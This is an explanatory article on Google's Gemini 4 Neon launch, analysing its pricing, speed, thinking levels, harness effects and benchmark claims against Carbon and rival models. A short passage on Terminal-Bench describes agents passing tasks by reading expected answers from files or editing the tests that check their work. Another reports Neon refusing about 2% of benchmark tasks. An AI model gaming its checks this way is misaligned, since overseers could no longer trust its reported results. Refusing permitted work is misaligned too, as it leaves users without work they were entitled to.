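# The Gemini 4 Neon launch and Google's claims of near-Carbon performance at lower cost

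## The Gemini 4 models and the terms needed to compare them

Gemini 4 Neon is a large language model, a program trained on text and other data to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Google released it on 18 November 2026 as the middle model of its Gemini 4 family, between Carbon, the strongest, and Hydrogen, a cheaper model for everyday work. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), presents it in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* as a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis. Google says Neon finishes tasks about three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost. Published estimates of the saving range from 17% to more than half, and much of that spread comes from testers comparing different settings of the two models.

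### Access and order of release

Most professional use of such models is through an API, an interface that lets a developer's program send requests to a model, with the developer paying for usage. Google made Neon available in its Gemini API on the day of the announcement, but only to paying customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the same date for Neon's general release to businesses. Subscribers to two of Google's paid plans, Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra, can select Neon in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's platform for writing software with AI.

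Developers can use Hydrogen through the API for free, and Google also offers it to every user of the app. Carbon has no free API tier, and in the app Google reserves it for Ultra subscribers, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (Park, 2026), a post on the forum for Korean users of the programming library PyTorch. A Pro subscriber can therefore use Neon in the app but not Carbon.

Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. Google announced the first, Argon, on 30 September 2026 and released it to developers on 13 October, the date in its API changelog. It announced Carbon on 28 October and made it generally available on 10 November. Google used the thirteen days between each announcement and release to give organisations that defend against cyberattacks a head start through its Fairwind Program. Hydrogen came out on 12 November and Neon six days later. Google released Neon to the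 public immediately, holding back only a special version, Neon for cyber, which it opened to approved defenders on 23 November.

Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) names Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, as the models Neon replaces. That wording fits Neon's place in Google's range better than it fits what happens to software already running. Google marked Argon as deprecated, meaning due to be retired, in a changelog entry of 1 December reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. From 15 December, Google will send every request for Argon to Carbon, at Carbon's rates. In the same entry, Google mentions Neon as an option for developers who want faster responses and a lower token bill per turn, but they have to switch to it themselves. Google had put no retirement notice for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the changelog by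 3 December.

### The jobs Google assigns to Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen

Google recommends Carbon for the hardest long projects and for deep research, and Hydrogen for everyday coding and for automated work where speed and efficiency matter. Neon is meant for frequent tasks that require deep reasoning in software engineering, scientific analysis, and knowledge work (for example, turning spreadsheets and PDFs into a report).

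According to Park, Google's guide to choosing a model advises developers to start new projects with Hydrogen. It recommends Neon for complex tasks that Hydrogen can't handle well enough but that don't need Carbon's additional checking. For bulk translation, summarising or data extraction, where a quick reply matters most, it recommends an older, smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google also suggests using the models together. In Antigravity, Neon can split a job among several copies of Hydrogen that work at the same time.

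Under the guide, Neon's value depends on whether it outperforms Hydrogen by enough to justify its higher price and comes close enough to Carbon that few people need the stronger model. Google's launch claims mostly compare Neon with Carbon, but a developer who follows the guide will compare it with Hydrogen first.

### What Google has disclosed about Neon's origin

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its limits and its tests. Park reports that, according to Neon's card, Google adapted Neon from Carbon and Neon's knowledge ends in March 2026. For later information, Neon relies on the user or a search tool.

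"Adapted from" could describe more than one method. Google may have trained a smaller network to imitate Carbon's answers, a method known as distillation, or it may have trained Carbon's own network further to work in fewer or quicker steps. Either method would make it unsurprising that Neon scores close to Carbon, and either would tend to pass on some of Carbon's weaknesses. Google's release notes do not identify the method. They also omit the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network, and the usual measure of its size), the training data and the amount of computing power used in training. Outsiders cannot inspect the network themselves because the model is closed and Google has not published its weights, according to TrustList's listing, *Gemini 4 Neon*.

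Google disclosed a little more about the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts, a type of network in which only some parts process any given token. It also states that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of an earlier model.

Neon's speed is only weak evidence about its size. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that Neon generated about 110 tokens a second and Carbon about 57. Neon could be faster because it is a smaller network, because it runs on faster chips, or because Google serves fewer customers at a time on each chip. "Middle model" therefore describes where Google places Neon in its range, and the model's actual size remains unknown.

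### Tokens and the context window

Language models process and generate text in units called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while "deprecation" may take two or three. Google charges by the token, with separate rates for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model generates).

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen each have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, usually rounded to a million, which is about 700,000 words of English. According to the Google Cloud notes, the input, the model's reasoning, its calls to outside tools and its final answer must all fit within that limit. If a customer sends 900,000 tokens of legal files, Neon has 148,576 left for its reasoning, tool calls and answer.

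Neon accepts text, images, audio, video, PDFs, and Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files. It produces text, including code. Developers can also connect it to tools, including web search, code execution, and "computer use", which lets the model operate a screen.

Google's overview page lists two maximum outputs for Neon, 64K and 1M tokens, without explaining the difference, so TrustList recorded neither. According to the release notes, an ordinary request returns at most 65,536 tokens, including reasoning. To get more, a developer's program can ask Neon to continue from where it stopped or start a job that runs in the background on Google's servers. Either method allows up to 1,048,576 tokens of output, minus the number of tokens in the input. The lower limit will apply to most users, and on hard problems the reasoning alone can use up much of it.

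### Thinking levels

Neon usually works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the user sees this text only in summary or not at all. Google calls this process "thinking", and the thinking level sets how much of it the model does. Neon's four levels are low, medium, high and xhigh (extra high). A developer might choose low for sorting customer emails and xhigh for tracing an obscure fault in a large program. Artificial Analysis calls the same setting "effort".

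Hydrogen was the first Gemini model to have xhigh, and Carbon does not have it. The defaults also differ. The table is based on the Google Cloud notes and Park's summary of Google's developer pages.

| | Carbon | Neon | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Google's intended use | Hardest long projects, deep research | Complex coding, knowledge work, science | Everyday coding and automated work |
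| Thinking levels | low, medium, high | low, medium, high, xhigh | low, medium, high, xhigh |
| Default level | medium | high | high |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Free API tier | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini app | Ultra subscribers | Pro and Ultra subscribers | All users |

These differences affect every comparison of Neon with Carbon. A developer who uses the default thinking level and swaps one model's name for the other moves from medium to high without noticing. Testers can compare the models at their top levels, xhigh for Neon and high for Carbon, or set both to high, which is Neon's second-highest level. Even then, "high" may not mean the same amount of thinking on both models. All three comparisons are reasonable, but they give different savings.

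Setting a thinking level also doesn't determine exactly how much a model thinks. Google Cloud's documentation page *Thinking* warns that a model may answer some requests without thinking, even when the developer has set a level. The only way to find out how much Neon thinks at a given level is to count the tokens it uses.

### Why more thinking costs more and takes longer

A language model writes its tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, and it writes its thinking the same way as its answer. Each additional thinking token therefore lengthens the user's wait. It also adds to the bill, because Google charges for thinking tokens at the output rate.

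Thinking can account for more than half of the tokens in an exchange, even for a school exercise. In a sample on the same documentation page, Google Cloud asks an earlier Gemini model to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The exchange used 1,525 tokens, of which 886 were thinking tokens. The other 639 covered the question and an answer that gave several methods of solving the equation.

Suppose a higher thinking level leads Neon to write 10,000 more thinking tokens on a problem. Those tokens add 15 cents to the cost at Neon's output price of $15 per million tokens, and about a minute and a half to the response time at the 110 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured.

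These additions accumulate over a long task. Artificial Analysis ran its own set of tasks on Neon at its two upper levels. The average task cost $6.44 at xhigh. At high, it cost less than half of Carbon's $7.76, or under $3.88. Moving up one level therefore raised the average cost by at least 65%, although the model and token prices stayed the same.

The relation is not strict, since a model that thinks longer at the start may avoid a mistake that would have taken many more tokens to fix. The gap between those two bills suggests that such savings fell far short of offsetting the extra thinking on Artificial Analysis's tasks.

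### Agents, benchmarks, harnesses and cost per task

Google aims Neon largely at agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a website's broken login page might open the relevant files, change a few lines, run the site's tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. Each step is a new request to the model, and each request usually includes the record of earlier steps. A forty-step task can therefore involve forty rounds of thinking, with much of the same input sent each time. Google reduces the cost of this repetition by charging much less for cached input, meaning material it has recently processed and receives again.

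Testers compare models by giving them the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. For example, a benchmark might consist of 500 known bugs in real software, with a point for each fix that passes the project's own tests. A score measures how well a model does the benchmark's tasks, and it is evidence about how well the model would do a particular company's work only to the extent that the work resembles those tasks. The benchmark discussed most often in connection with Neon is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several other benchmarks into one score.

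An agent also needs software that passes on instructions, runs the tools and returns their results. In a test, this software is called the harness, and it can change the score. A harness that reruns the code's tests after every edit will catch errors that a simpler one misses, even with the same model. When Artificial Analysis compared coding agents, it ran Neon in Antigravity CLI, the text-terminal version of Google's coding platform, and ran models from Google's rival Anthropic in that company's own program, Claude Code. The results therefore describe pairs of model and harness. They are useful to someone choosing between the two products, but it is harder to tell from them which model is more capable.

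Cost per task is the average amount spent on one attempt at a benchmark task. It is often confused with token price, but it also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Suppose an agent finishes a job on Neon with 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input and output cost 30 cents each, for a total of 60 cents. A rival with half those prices that needed twice as many tokens would also cost 60 cents. If it needed more than twice as many, it would cost more than Neon despite its lower token prices.

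Time per task depends on how fast a model writes, how much it writes, and how long its tools take to run. A model that writes twice as fast will not finish in half the time if it also writes more, or if it spends much of the task waiting for a program to compile.

Both averages depend on the tasks measured. The $6.44 average that Artificial Analysis reports comes from tasks that took Neon about 21 minutes each at its highest thinking level. Using Neon to summarise a ten-page contract would cost a few cents.

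## What Google said about Neon at launch

Google said that Neon finishes tasks about three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, and that Neon's cost per task at the default thinking level is 32% lower than Carbon's. It also said that Neon has "frontier-level" intelligence, an industry term for ability close to that of the best models from any company. Google published a table of 18 benchmarks comparing Neon with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Neon has the highest score on 15 of them.

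Google reported the 32% saving for one thinking level and its best-known ability score for another, and a customer can't use both levels for the same request.

### Three times faster at 60% of the cost

This claim was the most widely repeated and had the fewest conditions attached. Free Press Journal attributes it to Google without giving a thinking level. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon, claiming 3x faster task completion* (2026) is slightly more precise, giving 60% as the cost per task. Neither report specifies the tasks, Carbon's thinking level or the Carbon price behind the figures.

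The figures spread as a slogan, *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'*, which Constantin (2026) quoted in a headline the day after the launch. The summary line of Kavukcuoglu's announcement describes the cost only as "lower". The round figures may have come from a post on X by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Free Press Journal embedded in its report.

Google's "three times faster" claim seems to refer to how quickly Neon finishes a job, not how quickly it writes. According to Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026), Google promises fast end-to-end task completion, which would include the model's thinking and the time its tools take to run. On that reading, a job that takes Carbon half an hour would take Neon ten minutes.

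The figure is also close to one measured ratio of the two models' writing speeds. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O’Shei, 2026) reports a blogger's readings from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Neon ran at 127 tokens a second there and Carbon at 46, a ratio of 2.8. The speeds that Artificial Analysis measured give a ratio of only 1.9.

The gain on a whole job can be smaller, as 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Neon是好车，奈何Antigravity跑不起来* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, points out. If Carbon spent 20 minutes of a job writing and 10 waiting for software tests, a model that wrote the same text 2.8 times as fast would take about 17 minutes in all, only 1.7 times as fast.

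Measurements by Artificial Analysis roughly suggest that Google's "three times faster" is plausible with both models at the high thinking level. On its tasks, Carbon at high took about 36 minutes and Neon at xhigh about 21, which makes Neon 1.7 times as fast. Neon's tasks cost about 60% as much at high as at xhigh, or less. If the time fell by the same proportion, they took under 13 minutes at high, about a third of Carbon's time. But Neon cost less than half as much as Carbon on those tasks, so Google's 60% figure must come from other tasks or settings.

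It is also uncertain which Carbon price to compare with Neon's. On launch day, Carbon had an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google had announced a standard price of $4 and $20 from December. AlternativeTo compared Neon's $3 and $15 with the introductory price, while 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AI「Gemini 4 Neon」発表 Carbonを基に作り替え、API料金は入力3ドル* (2026) used the December price.

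Google more likely based its claim on the standard price than on the introductory one. At the standard price, Neon's tokens cost 75% as much as Carbon's, so Neon would cost 60% as much to run if it used 80% as many tokens (0.60 ÷ 0.75) with the same mix of input and output. At the introductory price, Neon's tokens cost 150% as much, so it would have to use only 40% as many (0.60 ÷ 1.50). If Google did assume the standard price, a customer who switched from Carbon to Neon for the same work in November would have paid about 20% more instead of 40% less.

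Google also says Neon can run the Gemini app's "Tasks" feature, which handles errands with several steps, faster than larger models can, according to すまほん!!'s *まさかのOpus5.5超え！Googleの新中位AI「Gemini 4 Neon」発表！* (2026). Google gives no number for the speed difference this time.

### The 32% saving at the default level

Google was more specific about the 32% saving. It applies at Neon's default level, high, according to Free Press Journal and AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), an automated summary of Google's announcement. A job that costs $10 with Carbon would cost $6.80 with a 32% saving and $6 under the 60% claim, so both figures can be true only if they describe different comparisons.

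Google specified the high level for Neon but not the level for Carbon, which may have run at high or at its default, medium. If Google compared the models at their default levels, that would help explain why its 32% saving is smaller than the saving of more than half that Artificial Analysis found with both models at high. Carbon should think less at medium and so cost less, which would reduce Neon's saving. A different set of tasks could also reduce it.

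Reports also disagree about where the saving comes from. According to Free Press Journal, Google based its cost claims on Neon using fewer tokens to finish work, not on a lower price per token. Constantin writes the opposite, citing Artificial Analysis, which found that Neon used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon and was cheaper only because each token cost less.

The thinking level explains most of this disagreement. Constantin's figures are for Neon at xhigh, where it thinks longest. At high, Neon cost less than half as much as Carbon on the same tasks. Its tokens are only 25% cheaper, so it must also have used fewer of them. Compared with Carbon at its standard price, Neon would reach Google's 32% saving by using just 9% fewer tokens.

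### What "frontier-level" covers

In the announcement, as Constantin quotes it, Kavukcuoglu promises "frontier-level reasoning for complex, high-frequency workflows". "Frontier-level" has no agreed threshold, so it could mean that Neon equals the best models or only that it comes close. Google's evidence fits the weaker meaning. Google cites Neon's third place, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Neon scored 61.

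Neon reached 61 at xhigh. At high, the default level, it scored 59.6, slightly below Carbon's 60, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시*. Neon's third-place ranking reflects its performance at xhigh, where Artificial Analysis measured a saving of about 17% over Carbon. The saving is larger at high, but there Neon scores level with Carbon or just under it. That is still a good bargain, but no single setting delivers all the headline figures.

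AlternativeTo reports that Google still calls Carbon its most capable model overall but says Neon outperforms it on certain tasks. A separate Google chart of the Gemini 4 family, which すまほん!! reproduces, lists index scores of 61 for Neon, 60 for Carbon and 54 for Hydrogen, each at its highest thinking level. Google advises developers to start with Hydrogen, and for those who do, Neon's seven-point lead over Hydrogen matters more than its one-point lead over Carbon.

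### The table against Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol

Neon has the highest score on 15 of 18 benchmarks, by すまほん!!'s count. Opus 5.5 beats it on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, and GPT-6.2 Sol beats it on Chartography, a test of reading charts. The main rows are below. Neon's FrontierCode score is from AiSeek, and the other figures are from すまほん!!'s copy of the table.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Neon | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
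|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1 | Composite of several benchmarks | 61 | 59 | 57 |
| Vals Index v2.2 | Composite from the testing firm Vals AI | 70.9% | 70.1% | 66.1% |
| CursorBench 4.1 | Coding, set by the maker of the coding tool Cursor | 65.4% | 58.1% | no score |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Jobs done by typing commands in a terminal | 65.2% | 65.8% | 61.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 46.2% | higher than Neon | not higher than Neon |

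AiSeek lists three more of Google's scores for Neon: 71.3% on HLE-Diamond, which has very hard questions from many academic subjects; 84.0% on RiemannBench, which covers advanced mathematics; and 70.5% on Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific work done in a terminal. None of these is among the three benchmarks on which a rival in the table beat Neon.

Counting wins treats a seven-point lead the same as a lead of less than one point. Neon beats Opus 5.5 by 7.3 points on CursorBench, where Opus 5.5 was its only rival because GPT-6.2 Sol has no score. Neon leads Opus 5.5 by 0.8 points on the Vals Index and trails it by 0.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

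Gaps that small can come from the choice of tasks. When a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual estimate of the score's standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 65% on a benchmark of 200 tasks, that is 3.4 percentage points. With another 200 tasks of the same kind, the score would typically have moved by about that much. Part of this error cancels when the two models are compared, because both attempt the same tasks, but a gap of 0.6 points on a benchmark of that size is about one task. Neon's loss on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and its win on the Vals Index are better read as ties.

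Refusals may also have affected the Terminal-Bench row. AiSeek reports that Neon refused 1.98% of the tasks in the previous version, Terminal-Bench 4.0. If it refused the same share of version 4.1 and each refusal counted as a failure, refusals lowered its score by about 1.3 points, assuming it would have passed those tasks at its usual rate. Those points would have put it ahead of Opus 5.5. A user who needs the work done may still count a refusal as a failure.

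Results across the 18 rows are correlated, because a model that is good at coding will tend to do well on every coding row. Google also chose which benchmarks to include. The table supports the claim that Neon is competitive with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol over a wide range of tests, but it is much weaker evidence that Neon would beat them on five jobs out of six.

### How a developer fills in such a table

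To add a row to its table, a company picks a benchmark and a version, then either tests each model itself or copies a score that someone else has published. If it runs the test, it also chooses the thinking level, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Any of these can differ between two scores in the same row.

Google (2026) explained several of these choices in its evaluation notes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier model. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google ran its own models and took rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, using only results from the benchmark's default harness, Terminus 2. Every model in that row therefore used the same harness, though different people ran the tests. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Google ran its own models five times each and averaged the scores. It used an internal version of Antigravity, so outsiders without that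 version can't repeat the test exactly.

Averaging five runs reduces the effect of chance differences between attempts, such as when an agent fixes a bug on one attempt and misses it on the next. It doesn't reduce the effect of which tasks were chosen, because all five runs use the same ones.

Google by default used results from other companies' models at their maximum thinking setting, or the best results it could find when those weren't available. This favors those models on ability, since more thinking usually raises a score, but a table of scores doesn't show the extra time and cost.

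Google may have changed some of these practices by the time it tested Neon, but the Neon scores also come from mixed settings. AiSeek lists xhigh for the Intelligence Index and high for Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, so both of Neon's losses to Opus 5.5 came at Neon's second-highest thinking level. If Google still tests rivals at their maximum, Opus 5.5 had an advantage on those tests. Neon might have won at least the closer one at xhigh, but more thinking sometimes lowers scores. On GDP.pdf, an Artificial Analysis test, Neon scored 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh.

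The scoring rule can matter as much as the level. すまほん!! labels the Terminal-Bench 4.1 figures as accuracy corrected for cheating. An agent with terminal access can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or editing the test that checks its work. A corrected score doesn't count such passes. Comparing one company's corrected score with another's uncorrected one would put the company that checked for cheating at a disadvantage.

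Outside testers produce some of the rows in Google's table. Artificial Analysis runs the Intelligence Index itself and tests every company's models the same way, so its row is easier to trust than one for which Google ran Neon and copied the other models' scores.

### SWE-sweep in two harnesses

Google reported two scores for Neon on SWE-sweep, a software engineering benchmark. According to AiSeek, they were 12.8% and 39.0%, in the mini-SWE and Antigravity harnesses respectively.

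The name mini-SWE suggests mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small open-source program that lets a model do little more than run commands and read the results. The model has to find the relevant files, keep track of its plan and decide when to test its work, all through the command line. A fuller harness can handle some of this, for example by searching the code or shortening the record of earlier steps before it fills the context window.

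Antigravity lets Neon delegate work to copies of Hydrogen. If Google allowed this during the test, the 39.0% score reflects the combined work of both models. It isn't clear from AiSeek's account whether Google did, and AiSeek gives no time limit or number of attempts for either run.

The 26-point gap is large even for a change of harness. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed coding benchmarks in May, estimated that changing the harness usually moves the same model's score by 10 to 20 points. Neon may have trained on Antigravity's tools, which would make an unfamiliar harness harder for it. The small harness may also run out of steps or context on long tasks. The two total scores don't show which of these explains the gap. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a Google post for developers, says more generally that a lower pass rate doesn't show whether an agent misread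 an unclear request, forgot to run the tests or invented a command option. To find the cause, Google would have to switch off Antigravity's features one at a time and repeat the benchmark.

A gap this wide could reverse a ranking. A rival that scored 30% on SWE-sweep in its own maker's harness would look clearly worse than Neon at 39.0%, but more than twice as good as Neon at 12.8%. To rank the models themselves, a tester has to run both in the same harness.

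The 39.0% figure is more relevant to a team that plans to use Neon in Antigravity. A team that calls Neon through the API from its own simple agent should expect closer to 12.8% on tasks like these, at least until it improves the agent.

The harness also affects cost, because a cheaper attempt saves money only if it succeeds often enough. As an example with invented prices, suppose an attempt costs $5 in the small harness and $10 in Antigravity because Antigravity sends more requests. Antigravity then looks twice as expensive per task. But with success rates of 12.8% in the small harness and 39.0% in Antigravity, each solved task costs about $39 in the small harness and about $26 in Antigravity. The same calculation applies to any claim about cost per task.

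### The choice of rivals

Google's table leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that scored above Neon on the Intelligence Index. *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* notes the omission and describes the two rivals in the table as similarly priced.

There is a reasonable case for comparing models of similar price, since a customer considering a middle-tier model has usually decided not to pay for the top one. Opus 5.5 is a natural alternative for such a customer. In *Gemini 4 Neon Review*, an engineer's assessment from the day after the launch, Aleinikov (2026) asks whether Neon can replace either Opus 5.5 or Carbon. A table in which the most expensive models won most of the rows would have helped less with that decision.

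The argument is weaker if price is measured per finished task. In Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents, the average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2. Google included Opus 5.5 even though it cost 84% more per task than Neon and was closer in cost to Fable 5.2, so price alone is a weak reason for leaving out Fable 5.2.

That doesn't justify leaving out GPT-6.2 Astra. *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* reports that on the Intelligence Index, Neon at xhigh cost 36% less per task than Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting, but more than Astra at its maximum. Astra also scored higher, 62 to Neon's 61. Astra is the most important rival to check for customers who pay by the task and do work like the tasks in the index.

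Google called Neon "frontier-level", which compares it with the best models available, but readers can't judge that claim from a table that omits the two leaders. With both included, Neon would fall from first to third in the Intelligence Index row, and its total of 15 wins would drop by at least one. Fable 5.2 also leads Neon by 75.0% to 70.7% on CWE-Bench v2, a cybersecurity benchmark.

Neon would not have lost every row to the two omitted models. Its score on Artificial Analysis's coding agent index was in line with Fable 5.2's, at less than half the cost per task. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Neon came first on LiveBench 2.0, a set of mostly agentic tests run by the company Abacus AI, with 87.4% against 84.9% for each of the omitted models. However, the report dates the data to 6 November, twelve days before Google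 released Neon. Abacus AI may have had early access, or the date may be wrong, so the result needs checking against LiveBench's own records.

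## What the token prices of Neon and Carbon imply

Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. When Google released Neon, its tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's, which were still at their introductory price. Carbon's price doubled on 1 December, so Neon's tokens are now 25% cheaper. The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

### The price list

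The price tracker ModelIndex.ai recorded Neon's rates in *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and Hydrogen's in *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026). *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives Carbon's rates before and after the increase. All prices below are in US dollars per million tokens, and the output rates also apply to thinking tokens.

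| | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch or flex (input / output) | Priority (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $5.40 / $27.00 |
| Carbon, introductory price | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $3.60 / $18.00 |
| Carbon, standard price | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $7.20 / $36.00 |
| Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $2.70 / $13.50 |

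Batch is for large sets of requests that a customer submits together and collects later, flex is for individual requests that can wait, and priority is for requests that Google should handle ahead of others. Batch and flex cost half a model's ordinary rate, and priority costs 1.8 times that rate. These multipliers are the same for all three models, so the percentage difference between Neon and Carbon stays the same when a customer uses the same service for both. But Neon at the priority rate costs 35% more than Carbon at its ordinary rate, and Neon at the flex rate costs the same as Hydrogen at its ordinary rate.

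Neon has no surcharge for long prompts, according to TrustList. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models Neon is meant to replace, cost $2 for input and $12 for output with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens in Google's August price list, and $4 and $18 with longer ones. A customer moving from 3.1 Pro to Neon therefore pays more per token for short prompts and less for long ones.

A price for Neon reportedly appeared in billing information before the announcement, which Kavukcuoglu published at 21:00 UTC on 18 November. Google then published the rates itself. らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4 Neonを発表 API提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item, reproduces Google's sentence giving the $3 and $15 rates and describing the $0.15 cached rate as a 95% discount.

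### From token counts to a bill

A customer can work out the cost of a job from three token counts:

bill = fresh input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug over a series of requests. It sends 200,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,800,000 tokens of cached input, mostly project files and earlier steps that it sends repeatedly. The model generates 50,000 output tokens, including thinking tokens.

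| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | $0.60 | $0.27 | $0.75 | $1.62 |
| Carbon, standard price | $0.80 | $0.36 | $1.00 | $2.16 |
| Carbon, introductory price | $0.40 | $0.18 | $0.50 | $1.08 |

Output makes up 2.4% of the tokens in this job but 46% of the bill, while cached input makes up 88% of the tokens and 17% of the bill.

Caching affects the cost of this job more than the choice of model does. If Google charged all two million input tokens at the full rate, the job would cost $6.75 on Neon, over three times its cost on standard Carbon with caching. An agent can lose the discount by changing something near the start of its prompt, since providers generally reuse only an unbroken run of text from the beginning. It can also lose the discount by waiting so long between requests that the cache expires.

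The formula leaves out some charges. Google's August price list includes an hourly fee for storing cached tokens of $1 per million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $4.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ModelIndex.ai lists a "cache write" charge of $0.083 per million tokens for Neon. Five minutes of storage at $1 an hour would cost the same amount, so Neon may carry the lower fee. At that rate, storing 180,000 tokens for an hour would add 18 cents.

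Google also charges $14 per thousand web searches after the first 5,000 each month, and a single request can set off several searches. If the agent in the example made 20 paid searches, they would add 28 cents to the bill on either model. Neon would then cost $1.90 and standard Carbon $2.44, and the saving would shrink from 25% to 22%.

### How the end of Carbon's introductory price reversed the order

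Neon's rates for input, cached input and output are each exactly 25% lower than Carbon's standard rates and 50% higher than its former introductory rates. If both models use the same number of each type of token, the same percentages apply to the total cost of any job, whatever the mix.

The arithmetic gets simpler still, because Google prices cached input at a twentieth of fresh input, and output at five times fresh input, for all these models. Any job can be expressed as an equivalent amount of fresh input:

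equivalent input = fresh input + cached input ÷ 20 + 5 × output

The repair job comes to 200,000 + 90,000 + 250,000 = 540,000 equivalent tokens. At each model's input price, it costs $1.62 on Neon, $2.16 on standard Carbon and $0.81 on Hydrogen.

iFynx's *Gemini 4 Carbon API Price Doubles on 1 December* (2026), a post by a company that builds AI features for apps, gives the example of a support assistant that answers 10,000 requests a day, each with about 2,000 input and 500 output tokens. Its monthly bill on Carbon was $2,700 in November and is now $5,400. The same traffic on Neon would cost $4,050, halfway between the two.

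Google gave notice of Carbon's price rise when it announced the model on 28 October. A footnote said that the $4 and $20 rates would follow the introductory period but gave no date, as TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) notes. Google announced the date of the rise on 10 November, when it opened Carbon to developers. It did not specify an hour or time zone, according to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026). On 30 November iFynx still expected the rise the next day, and on 1 December Faisal reported that the new rates had taken effect. Faisal's article is a small outlet's account of a price list, and a customer's December bill would be stronger evidence. But the figures match Google's schedule exactly, so the price very probably rose as planned.

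The two accounts disagree about Argon, which had the same introductory price as Carbon. iFynx treats $2 and $10 as Argon's lasting price and advises teams to move routine work there. Faisal reports that Argon's price doubled on the same day. If so, the move would not lower the price per token. Faisal's report is later and says Google's pricing page had labelled both models' launch rates as introductory. The disagreement only matters until 15 December, when Google starts sending requests for Argon to Carbon and charging Carbon's rates.

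Neon and Carbon were on sale together at Carbon's introductory price for less than two weeks. During that time, Neon had the higher token prices, although Google promoted it as the cheaper model. On 19 November, *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* correctly listed Neon at $3 and $15 and Carbon at $2 and $10. Carbon's token prices have since doubled, so a team that chose it for its lower prices needs to compare the two again.

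### How many more tokens Neon can use

Let *r* be the number of tokens Neon uses for a job divided by the number Carbon uses, and suppose the ratio is the same for fresh input, cached input and output. Against standard Carbon:

Neon's bill = 0.75 × *r* × Carbon's bill

Neon's token prices are 0.75 times standard Carbon's, so Neon can use up to a third more tokens of every kind before it costs more. In the repair job, that would be about 267,000 fresh, 2,400,000 cached and 67,000 output tokens, which would cost $2.16 on Neon. Neon's prices were 1.5 times Carbon's introductory prices, so it had to use a third fewer tokens to break even.

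A model that thinks longer may use more output tokens without using more input, which would let Neon's output grow further before it lost its price advantage. The 54-cent gap between $1.62 and $2.16 buys 36,000 output tokens at Neon's rate, so Neon could write 86,000 tokens instead of 50,000, or 72% more, before its cost matched Carbon's.

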